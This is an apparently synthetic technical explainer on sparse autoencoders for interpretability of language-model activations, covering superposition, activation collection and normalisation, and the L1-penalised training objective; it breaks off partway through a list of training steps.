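# Sparse autoencoders for finding features in mid-layer activations without choosing concepts first

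## What the method takes apart, and why

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list it learned during training. Researchers want this because they can't read the snapshots as they are. Nobody labels the data beforehand, so the list can include properties that no researcher had in mind. Most SAE research is on language models and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a trained network gets from input to output by examining what happens inside it.

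### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, begins by splitting text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looking up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which copies information from other token positions to the present one, and a feed-forward layer, or MLP, which works on each position separately. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. After the last block, an unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

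Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have added. An activation is the vector of numbers a network holds at one layer for one input position, so a passage of 100 tokens yields 100 residual-stream activations at each layer. Each activation has a few hundred coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

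The obvious way to read such a vector is one number at a time. Perhaps coordinate 17 tracks whether the text is in French. For the residual stream there is little reason to expect this. Every layer reads from the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate all those matrices to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs and completely different coordinates. Interpretability researchers express this by saying that the stream has no privileged basis. (The neurons inside a feed-forward layer are different. Each goes through a nonlinear function on its own, which does make the individual coordinates special.)

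The stream is also crowded. As Elhage and colleagues note, one feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions a hundred to one.

### Features as directions

If single coordinates carry no fixed meaning, directions still might. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

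x ≈ s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₘwₘ

Here x is the activation, each w is a fixed direction for one feature, and each s is the strength of that feature on the current input. A feature is a property of the input that the model is thought to represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this token is part of a surname". Only the last step, combining the features into the activation, has to be linear. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) stresses that the strengths are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. For example, a model may need many layers to compute whether a sentence is sarcastic, but the hypothesis concerns only how it represents the result.

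The classic evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) adds an example in which the log-odds that a model's output will be French are a linear function of its representation of the input. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a single direction separated true statements from false ones across varied topics.

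In each of these cases, somebody picked a concept and then found a direction for it. The formula makes a stronger claim, that the whole activation can be broken down into such directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the linear representation hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. A sparse autoencoder relies on one of the more demanding versions, since it is meant to account for everything in the vector at once.

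### More features than dimensions

A 512-dimensional space has at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a model of English text has far more than 512 useful features to represent. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the extra features by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. The number of such directions can grow exponentially with the dimension. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea of superposition to studies of word embeddings published between 2016 and 2018.

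When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too. This interference is tolerable because features are sparse. Most text is not in French and does not cite a court case, so only a few features are active on any given token and can interfere with each other.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example small enough to compute by hand, with three features in a plane. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from a common centre, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two, which measures their overlap, is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the activation is the first arrow. To read the features back, we take the activation's dot product with each arrow, which gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, then sets the negative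 numbers to zero, leaving 1, 0 and 0. These readings exactly match the strengths of the three features, even though the features are stored in only two dimensions.

The readings become wrong when the first two features are active together. Their arrows sum to the opposite of the third arrow, so the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, and after the ReLU both active features appear at half their true strength. When all three features are equally active, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when nothing is active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

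How much collisions matter depends on how often they happen. If each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the others, then collisions occur on only about one in a hundred of the inputs that have any active feature. That share rises to four in seven if each feature is active half the time.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can learn such arrangements. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. When the features were nearly always active, the networks kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the networks packed in more, first as pairs pointing in opposite directions and then as triangles, pentagons and other regular figures. In the triangle, each feature gets two thirds of a dimension. A purely linear version, with no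 ReLU at the end, never packed in more features than it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues caution that the neat geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy setting, and that it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

For large language models the evidence is less direct. Much of it consists of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Superposition would explain them, but so would features that don't overlap and are simply not aligned with individual neurons. Shi and colleagues show this by rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees, after which each neuron responds to both features, although the features remain perpendicular and no information is lost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, accordingly still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) observes that earlier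 tests relied on features the experimenters had defined, and sets up a more natural test by compressing a layer of 8,192 sparse neurons, trained on ordinary text, into 1,024 dense ones. Finding far more features than neurons in a layer would not establish superposition either, because *The Ball and the Box* (2026) argues that this is compatible with several mechanisms.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

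If features are directions, there are two common ways to find them. One is to train a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a labelled concept from activations. To probe for French, a researcher collects sentences in French and in other languages, records the activations at some layer, and fits a weighted sum of the coordinates that separates the two groups. If the sum also separates new sentences, the layer holds information about French that a linear function can extract, though the model may not use it. A poor score may mean that the information is absent or that a linear probe can't fully extract it. Shi and colleagues analyse two sparse features that share one dimension and point in opposite directions. They find that the best linear function captures half of each feature's variance however sparse the features become, while a function with a ReLU captures nearly all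 of it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer, trained to rebuild activations while keeping few of its hidden units active. Each hidden unit is called a latent. An active latent adds its own fixed vector, the decoder direction, to the reconstruction, in proportion to how active it is. The full set of decoder directions is the SAE's dictionary. The reconstruction has the same form as the formula above, with latents in place of feature strengths and decoder directions in place of the w's. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has coordinates because, under superposition, there are more features than coordinates. Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most, returns at most one direction per dimension, so it could not list all the features. A latent is only a candidate for a feature, because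 the training objective rewards accurate rebuilding with few active latents and does not test whether the model uses the directions.

Unlike a probe, an SAE is trained without a concept chosen in advance, so researchers learn what it has found only after training.

### From image patches to language models

The mathematics comes from the study of vision. Cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a general principle could account for this. They treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient. They found the patterns with an algorithm that minimised the error of the rebuilt image plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. One penalty they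 tried was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which is the L1 penalty of today's autoencoders.

They ran it with 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches cut from ten pictures of natural scenery. Most of the patterns became short, oriented edges, much like the stimuli that the cortical cells respond to most strongly. PCA on such patches gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The algorithm had no information about edges or brains, so this result makes blind discovery look promising. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then concentrated on the case that matters for superposition, where the patterns overlap and outnumber the effective dimensions of the input.

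Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge applied the idea to superposition in December 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial activations from a known set of directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and trained an autoencoder on them with an L1 penalty. Its decoder directions closely matched the true ones. The match held over almost a tenfold range of penalty strengths, and for dictionaries up to about eight times larger than the true set. They also found that an autoencoder with too weak a penalty could reconstruct the data well and still get the directions wrong. Good reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the right directions in a real model, where the true ones are unknown.

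The method gave less clear results on a real model, a six-layer transformer. Dictionaries of different sizes should match if both have found the true features, but here they often differed a good deal. Sharkey later called the language-model results underwhelming and suspected too little training was the cause. He also regretted publishing a tentative estimate of over 100,000 features for a model with 256 dimensions, which he thought readers had taken too seriously.

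Two teams took the method further in 2023. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. Sharkey supervised the other project, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, in which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues applied L1 autoencoders mainly to the residual stream. They used two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions in the stream) and Pythia-410M (1,024). They ran the models over a public text collection, saved between 5 and 50 million activations from a layer, and trained an autoencoder on them in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

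GPT-4 wrote a description of each latent from text that strongly activated it, to test whether the latents were interpretable. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. On Pythia-70M, the SAE's latents scored well above the stream's coordinates, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA, a relative of PCA that looks for statistically independent directions). The stream's coordinates did no better than random directions, as expected from the rotation argument. Dictionaries with fewer latents than the stream has dimensions produced latents about as interpretable as those of larger dictionaries, so good scores alone are not evidence of superposition.

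Scores varied widely around the averages. Of the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary, one for words with the letter "W" scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one that GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. The SAE's advantage also shrank with depth. By layer 4 (of layers 0 to 5), ICA matched the SAE, although it had been fitted on only about 4 million activations, and in the last layer the SAE scored barely higher than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, which the scoring procedure cannot separate: SAEs may work less well in late layers, or the automatic descriptions may, since late features are often easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them.

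A second experiment did not use descriptions. In sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", the model should continue with "Bob". The team ran Pythia-410M on a variant with a different name, copied the values of selected latents from that run into the original one, and counted how many latents it took to shift the model's predictions by a given amount. It took fewer latents than principal components, but an autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no advantage over principal components. This experiment gives better evidence than the descriptions do that the directions are related to the model's own computation, though it covers only one simple task.

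The SAE's reconstructions were far from complete, and the model had been using a good deal of what they missed. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

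## Collecting and standardising the activations

An SAE can only find features that occur in the activations it trains on. Researchers therefore affect what it can find when they choose the model, the layer, the text and how to scale the activations, even though they don't choose concepts beforehand.

### Choosing a model and a layer

Researchers first need a model whose activations they can read. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, studied how typos and other unusual input affect language models. They could test OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only through its answers. For the internal analysis, they used Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public, and a small model that they trained on simple stories free of typos, so that typos would be new to it.

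The SAE is usually trained on a layer near the middle of the model. The first layers are still close to the token embeddings, so their features tend to concern particular words, while the last layers are turning the vector into a prediction of the next token. The middle layers should hold more abstract properties of the text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, gave roughly this reason for training SAEs halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They preferred the residual stream to the MLP layers because it has fewer coordinates, so training takes less compute, and because it may gather in one place a feature that several layers produce jointly. They found abstract features there, such as one for errors in code, but that doesn't show that another layer would have done worse.

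Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, went nearer the end. They wanted a layer with many features that had not yet specialised in predicting the next token, and chose one five sixths of the way through GPT-4 and one three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019. They also compared layers directly, by training SAEs with 32,768 latents at different depths of GPT-2 small, and the measures disagreed about which depth was best:

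- Latents in earlier layers were easier to explain as patterns of tokens.
- Latents in later layers did better on 61 labelled yes-or-no tasks, scored by the best single latent for each task. Removing one of them also affected fewer of the model's output scores.
- Reconstruction error rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. Yet putting the reconstructions back into the model did more damage the later the layer.

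SAEs on the final layer looked worse on inspection than those on layer 8, so Gao and colleagues used layer 8 from then on. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) also left the final layer out of their comparisons between layers, reasoning that its activations represent only the model's next-token predictions.

These results are decent evidence against choosing a layer near either end of the network, but they only weakly support choosing the exact middle. The comparison of layers covers one small model, and the labelled tasks would favour a layer well past halfway. Cunningham and colleagues' scores for automatic descriptions favour earlier layers, since the SAE's advantage in Pythia-70M shrank with depth.

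Published choices of layer vary. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) uses layer 6 of GPT-2 small, layer 8 of the 12-layer Pythia-160M and layer 12 of the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B. The Llama SAE that Suresh and colleagues used takes activations from layer 19 of 32. Layer numbers often start at zero, so "layer 3" of Pythia-70M in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) means the output of the fourth of six blocks. Suresh and colleagues recommend choosing the layer by performance on held-out data, like any other setting. That requires a task to measure performance on, which a purely exploratory search may not have.

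### From text to stored vectors

The text used to collect activations limits what the SAE can learn. If it contains no court citations, the SAE is unlikely to learn a latent for them. Researchers who want broad coverage therefore use large mixed collections such as the Pile. Latents can still generalise to other kinds of input. Templeton and colleagues trained on text alone, and some of their latents also responded to images of the same things.

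The researcher runs the text through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the vector at the chosen layer for each token. The same procedure works for images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) took activations from the last stage of an aircraft classifier, which divides each picture into a 7-by-7 grid, so each picture gave 49 vectors of 768 numbers.

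Padding, the filler that brings passages to equal length, carries no content and is not worth keeping. Lawson and colleagues also dropped the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text. The first position needs particular care because its vector can be far longer than the others. Gao and colleagues found that it was more than ten times as long at most layers of GPT-2 small, an instance of the extreme values called massive activations. They used passages of 64 tokens. In such a passage, a first vector exactly ten times as long as each of the others has 100/163, or 61%, of the total squared length. If an SAE is trained to minimise squared error on the raw vectors, much of its training could then go towards reconstructing that one token.

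Passage length also matters. Gao and colleagues found that later positions were harder to reconstruct, and suspect these positions hold more features. If so, short passages under-represent features that depend on a long context. Lawson and colleagues used passages of 2,048 tokens. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) keeps only the last token of each text. This suits a question about the text as a whole, but it left only about 206,000 training vectors per model. By contrast, Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations.

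Storage soon becomes a problem, since half a billion vectors from Gemma-2-2B take up 2.3 terabytes at 2,304 coordinates per vector and two bytes per coordinate. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the vectors are stored on disk in 16-bit form, split over several files, and training draws on a shuffled buffer of about 500,000 tokens that refills when half of it is gone. Without shuffling, each training batch would consist of neighbouring tokens from a few documents and would represent the whole collection poorly. Lawson and colleagues stored no activations and reran the model whenever they needed them, which saves disk space but requires more computation.

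### Keeping the data apart

An SAE needs no labels, but it can still overfit, particularly when trained on the same vectors many times. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports 20,000 training steps of at least 2,048 vectors each, on activations from 1.5 million tokens. Each vector was therefore used about 27 times or more. The reconstruction scores were measured on a separate set of 300,000 tokens.

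The activations need to be split into at least three sets: one for training the SAE, one for choosing settings such as the layer, dictionary size and penalty strength, and one used only for the final scores. Each document should go entirely into one set. Attention copies information between the tokens of a passage, so a test token is not really new if its neighbours were in the training set. Delisle and Tan (2026) split their data by article for one set of experiments in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. The means and standard deviations for standardisation should come from the training set alone.

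Later concept tests need their own labelled data, again split into one part for picking a latent and one for scoring it. Suppose we try 10,000 latents, all unrelated to the concept, on 100 sentences, half of which contain it. If each latent's response to each sentence were an independent coin toss, the best latent would still match about 69 of the 100 labels. On 100 new sentences, the same latent would match about 50.

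Sharma's study shows how easily the data used to choose latents can overlap with the data used to measure their effects. It divides the images 80/10/10 before extracting any activations and computes the mean from the training part only. But Sharma then chose eight latents by looking at the 50 test patches that activated each one most, and measured the effect of switching them off on those same patches. The effects may be smaller on other patches.

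### What standardisation does

Standardisation subtracts each coordinate's training mean μⱼ and divides by its training standard deviation σⱼ:

zⱼ = (xⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* applies this formula with statistics from 50,000 activations. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies it with statistics from its training split.

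The SAE now produces a reconstruction ẑ of the standardised vector, and we get back to the original units with x̂ⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼẑⱼ. The means cancel when we take the difference between the reconstruction and the target:

ẑⱼ − zⱼ = (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ) / σⱼ

Squaring and adding up over the coordinates gives

Σⱼ (ẑⱼ − zⱼ)² = Σⱼ (x̂ⱼ − xⱼ)² / σⱼ²

So the squared error on standardised data is the raw squared error with each coordinate's share divided by that coordinate's variance.

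If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 100 and 1, the first has 99.99% of the total variance. An SAE that always predicts the mean for the second coordinate has an average squared error of 1 there. An error of 10 on the first coordinate is only a tenth of its standard deviation, but it gives a squared error of 100. Training on raw data will therefore refine the first coordinate long before the second. After standardisation, predicting the mean for the second coordinate still gives an average squared error of 1, while an error of 10 in the first coordinate's original units gives 0.01.

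Standardisation amplifies the second coordinate whether it carries a weak but useful feature or noise, so it is an improvement only in the first case.

### Getting back to the raw space

Researchers often want to use the SAE on the original model, for instance to add a decoder direction to the residual stream. No retraining is necessary. A latent computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias and applies ReLU. With encoder weights aⱼ and bias b, the sum is

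Σⱼ aⱼzⱼ + b = Σⱼ (aⱼ/σⱼ)xⱼ + (b − Σⱼ aⱼμⱼ/σⱼ)

To apply the encoder to raw activations, we divide each weight by σⱼ and adjust the bias, which leaves the latent's activation unchanged. We multiply each decoder weight by σⱼ, so a latent that adds dⱼ to the standardised reconstruction adds σⱼdⱼ to the raw one. The decoder bias cⱼ becomes μⱼ + σⱼcⱼ.

The conversion can change angles drastically. In the example with standard deviations 100 and 1, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of −0.28. In raw units they become (60, 0.8) and (60, −0.8), with a cosine similarity of 0.9996. Anyone comparing two dictionaries therefore has to state which space they used. The conversion also changes both directions' lengths from 1 to about 60, so a latent's activation no longer equals the distance by which it moves the raw vector.

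### Why standardisation is not whitening

Standardisation works on each coordinate separately, but the residual stream's coordinate axes have no special status in principle. If we rotate the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees, each new coordinate is an equal mixture of the old ones, with a variance of 5,000.5. Standardisation now divides both by the same number, so the strong direction still has 10,000 times the variance of the weak one. In practice, the axes of trained models are not wholly arbitrary, because massive activations sit in a few particular coordinates. Standardisation shrinks those, but it can't remove variance that many coordinates share.

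With more coordinates, one direction can hold most of the variance even when every coordinate has the same variance. Suppose there are 100 standardised coordinates and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The total variance is 100, one for each coordinate. The direction in which all coordinates rise and fall together has a variance of 1 + 99 × 0.9 = 90.1, or 90.1% of the total, and each of the 99 directions perpendicular to it has 0.1%. An SAE that captured only the shared direction would have a low squared error despite missing the other 99 directions.

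Whitening removes this imbalance. It rotates the vectors onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation. Afterwards, every direction has the same variance, and no two coordinates are correlated. In the example, each direction would have 1% of the total variance.

### Comparing the normalisations

Standardisation and whitening are two of several options in use. They differ mainly in which errors they make expensive.

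| Method | Effect on the squared error | What the SAE no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Centring only | None | The average vector |
| One global scale | Divides all errors by the same number | The overall size of the activations |
| Unit norm per token | Divides each token's error by its squared length | How long each token's vector was |
| Standardisation | Divides each coordinate's error by its variance | The average vector; differences in spread between coordinates |
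| Whitening | Divides each principal component's error by its variance | The average vector; differences in spread between directions; correlations |

Sharma only centred the activations, which leaves their relative sizes and correlations intact. Templeton and colleagues multiplied every activation by one number, chosen to make the average squared length equal the number of coordinates. This changes the units but not the shape of the data. Standardising gives the same average squared length but also changes the coordinates' sizes relative to one another.

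Gao and colleagues subtracted from each vector the average of its own coordinates, then scaled the result to length 1. Every token then counts equally, so the huge first-position vectors no longer dominate. However, a latent can no longer respond to a vector's length, which may carry information, and returning to raw units requires each vector's original length. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* scales each vector to a common length and multiplies by the original length after decoding. A latent with the same activation on two tokens can therefore add vectors of different lengths to the raw reconstruction.

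The choice of scale also changes the effect of a given penalty strength. An L1-trained SAE minimises squared error plus λ times the sum of its latent activations. If we multiply all input activations by c and keep the decoder directions at length 1, the latent activations must grow by a factor of c to reconstruct the larger vectors, while the squared error grows by c². λ must therefore also grow by a factor of c to keep the two terms in balance. With 768 coordinates, going from an average length of √768 to a length of 1 means dividing λ by about 28.

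That conversion is exact only for a single global scale. The other methods change how heavily some errors count relative to others, so no value of λ reproduces the original problem. Templeton and colleagues used a λ of 5 and noted that this value is meaningful only with their normalisation. Gao and colleagues tried values from 0.0017 to 0.017 for their L1 SAEs on unit-length vectors, but we can't tell from these numbers which team imposed more sparsity. Even within one model, λ may not carry over from layer to layer, because Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of the raw vectors grows with depth. Each new setting requires tuning λ again and checking the resulting mean L0, the average number of active latents.

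### The evidence on whitening

Whitening was standard in classical sparse coding, but most SAE researchers skip it. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested whether they should use it. They first simulated two sparse features in a plane, mixed so that the data were correlated, and tried every pair of directions on a fine grid. The sparsest solution was the one closest to the true features only after whitening. The simulation has as many dimensions as features, so it leaves out superposition.

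They then trained SAEs with 16,384 or 65,536 latents on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens from the Pile. Some were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, at three values of λ. Others were TopK SAEs, which use no penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each vector, with k set to 80 or 160. For each setting, they trained one SAE with whitening and one without, on the same data in the same order. The settings they list make 12 ReLU pairs and 8 TopK pairs.

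The five scores come from SAEBench, a public set of tests, and higher is better for each. Two measure reconstruction, using the share of variance explained and how well the model still predicts text when the reconstructions replace its original activations. The other three are meant to reflect interpretability. Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can classify text on 35 labelled tasks. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) switches off latents linked to a distracting property, such as gender in a classifier of professions, and measures how much of that property's influence disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off latents linked to one class and measures whether classification gets worse only for that class.

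| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Text prediction preserved | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Sparse probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening slightly worsened reconstruction but improved sparse probing for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The differences in SCR and TPP were statistically significant only for the ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt report a 372% gain in TPP, but the starting score was close to zero, and the whitened ReLU SAEs still scored below the ordinary TopK SAEs on both SCR and TPP.

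Some of the ReLU gains may come from a change in sparsity. Sarawatula and Klindt computed the L1 penalty on the whitened scale and used the same three values of λ with and without whitening. The same λ can produce quite different sparsity on the two scales, and their results tables do not give the mean L0 of each pair. The TopK pairs avoid this problem because k fixes the number of active latents, and in those pairs only sparse probing clearly improved.

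Sarawatula and Klindt also departed from plain training on whitened data by reversing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so their SAEs still minimised error in raw units. They suggest that reconstruction got worse because whitening gives noisy directions as much importance as any other. That would be expected if the error were measured on whitened data, but here the low-variance directions still counted for little in the error. Separating these effects for L1 SAEs would require retuning λ until both members of each pair had the same mean L0, and running the comparison with the error measured in raw units and on whitened data.

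## The autoencoder, the L1 penalty and training

After collecting and scaling the activations, a researcher can build the SAE. It has two matrices and two lists of biases, and its training loss has two terms.

### The network and its loss

Let x be the vector that enters the SAE, standardised or not, and let z be the list of latent activations. The encoder computes z, the decoder turns z into the reconstruction x̂, and the loss measures how good the result is:

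z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this design on a one-layer transformer. Their inputs came from the 512 neurons of its MLP layer, but the same equations apply to a residual stream with 512 coordinates. The SAE they examined most closely had 4,096 latents, which gives these sizes:

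| Symbol | Meaning | Size |
|---|---|---|
| x | Input activation | 512 numbers |
| E | Encoder matrix, with one row of weights per latent | 4,096 × 512 |
| b | Encoder biases, one per latent | 4,096 numbers |
| z | Latent activations, none of them negative | 4,096 numbers |
| D | Decoder matrix, with one column (the decoder direction) per latent | 512 × 4,096 |
| c | Decoder bias | 512 numbers |
| x̂ | Reconstruction | 512 numbers |
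| λ | Penalty strength | One number, which the researcher chooses |

Training adjusts E, D, b and c, about 4.2 million numbers in all. Bricken and colleagues also tried dictionary sizes from 512 to 131,072 latents.

The SAE subtracts c from the input before the encoder computes its weighted sums, and the decoder adds c back at the end. A negative encoder bias acts as a threshold, because a latent becomes active only when its weighted sum exceeds the bias's absolute value.

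In the loss, ‖x − x̂‖² is the sum of the squared errors over all 512 coordinates. The second term is the L1 penalty, which here is the sum of the latent activations because they are never negative. Researchers would like to penalise the number of active latents, but almost any tiny change to the weights leaves that number the same, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They use the sum of the activations as a substitute because it changes smoothly.

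### Separate encoder and decoder weights

A sparse autoencoder can learn two vectors for each latent, one to detect a feature and one to write it back. Cunningham and colleagues used a single vector for both, which halves the memory and makes clear which vector represents the feature. They saw no loss of performance on residual-stream data, but some on MLP data.

Giving each latent separate encoder and decoder vectors helps when features overlap. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and only the second is active, with strength 1, so the input is (0.8, 0.6). If the first latent uses its feature's direction, (1, 0), as its encoder weights, its activation is 0.8 when it should be 0. With the encoder weights (1, −4/3), its activation is 0 for the second feature and still 1 for the first. The cosine similarity between these weights and the decoder direction is only 0.6.

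Bricken and colleagues found this kind of offset in their trained SAEs. Where several latents had similar decoder directions, the encoder weights tilted away from one another, which reduced false readings. In a replication published alongside their results, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of just 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights.

The encoder is weak by the standards of sparse coding, since it makes a single pass and doesn't refine its output. Bricken and colleagues regard this as an advantage. An iterative search might find features in the activations that the model itself can't extract, whereas an SAE's encoder has about the same power as one of the model's own MLP layers. The argument is plausible but untested, and Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) leave the question open in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*.

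### Why decoder directions have length 1

As written, the loss lets training reduce the L1 penalty without making the SAE any sparser. Suppose a latent has an activation of 0.8 and a decoder direction of length 1. If the decoder direction becomes ten times longer and the latent's encoder weights and bias become ten times smaller, the activation falls to 0.08, but the latent adds exactly the same vector to the reconstruction as before. The penalty on this latent is now a tenth of what it was. By repeating this rescaling, training could bring the whole penalty close to zero.

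Holding every decoder direction to length 1 closes the loophole and gives the activations a definite scale. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a dictionary does not determine the scale of its latents unless some convention fixes it. With directions of length 1, a latent with an activation of 0.8 moves the reconstruction by a distance of 0.8 in the space where the SAE was trained. Another solution is to leave the lengths free and multiply each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty, as Templeton and colleagues did for Claude 3 Sonnet.

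### What the penalty does to a latent

Suppose that an input lies at a distance x along a single decoder direction of length 1, so that a latent activation of z gives a reconstruction of z. The loss is

(x − z)² + λz

Its derivative with respect to z is −2(x − z) + λ, which is zero when

z = x − λ/2

If x is smaller than λ/2, then x − λ/2 is negative, which ReLU does not allow. The loss increases as z rises above zero, so the best value is zero. The formula z = max(0, x − λ/2), which statisticians call soft thresholding, covers both cases. A latent with an encoder weight of 1 and a bias of −λ/2 computes it exactly.

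The subtraction happens because raising z removes a lot of squared error when z is far below x but almost none when z is close to x, while the L1 penalty grows by λ per unit throughout. The total loss is therefore lowest before z reaches x. In an example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, x and λ are both 1 and the best activation is 1/2, even though the SAE could have reconstructed the input perfectly.

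With two perpendicular directions, the formula applies to each latent separately. Take the input (0.9, 0.2) and let the two directions be the coordinate axes:

| λ | Latents | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.9, 0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.49 |

At λ = 0.6, the penalty switches off the weaker latent, as researchers want, but it also lowers the stronger latent from 0.9 to 0.6. This second effect is called shrinkage, and it doesn't increase sparsity, because the stronger latent is active either way. The missing weaker latent accounts for 0.04 of the 0.13 squared error, and shrinkage accounts for the other 0.09. An SAE that dropped the weaker latent and left the stronger one at 0.9 would be just as sparse, with less than a third of the error.

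Shrinkage also distorts the relative strengths of latents. At λ = 0.2, both latents lose 0.1, so the stronger one falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the weaker one from 0.2 to 0.1. The stronger latent then appears 8 times as strong as the weaker one, when it was really 4.5 times as strong.

When decoder directions overlap, the x in the formula becomes whatever the other latents leave unexplained along this latent's direction. The penalty then also influences which directions the SAE learns. Suppose two features often occur together, each with strength 1, so that the input is (1, 1). Two latents along the axes would reconstruct it perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. A single latent along the diagonal would also reconstruct it perfectly, but its activation would be √2, so the penalty would be only about 1.41λ. An SAE may therefore learn a latent for "French legal text" even if the model represents "French"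 and "legal text" separately. Penalising the number of active latents would also favour the combined latent, so this is a risk of rewarding sparsity in general.

### The training loop

Researchers differ in the details, but training usually goes like this:

1. Fill the matrices with small random numbers and scale each column of D to length 1. Bricken and colleagues start c at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations.
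2. Draw a batch of activations in random order. Bricken and colleagues took 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors and trained on batches of 8,192 without using any vector twice.
3. Set λ for this step. A common practice is to raise it gradually from zero to its final value early in training. The decoder directions are random at first, so most latents explain very little, and the full penalty could switch them off before they have learned anything.
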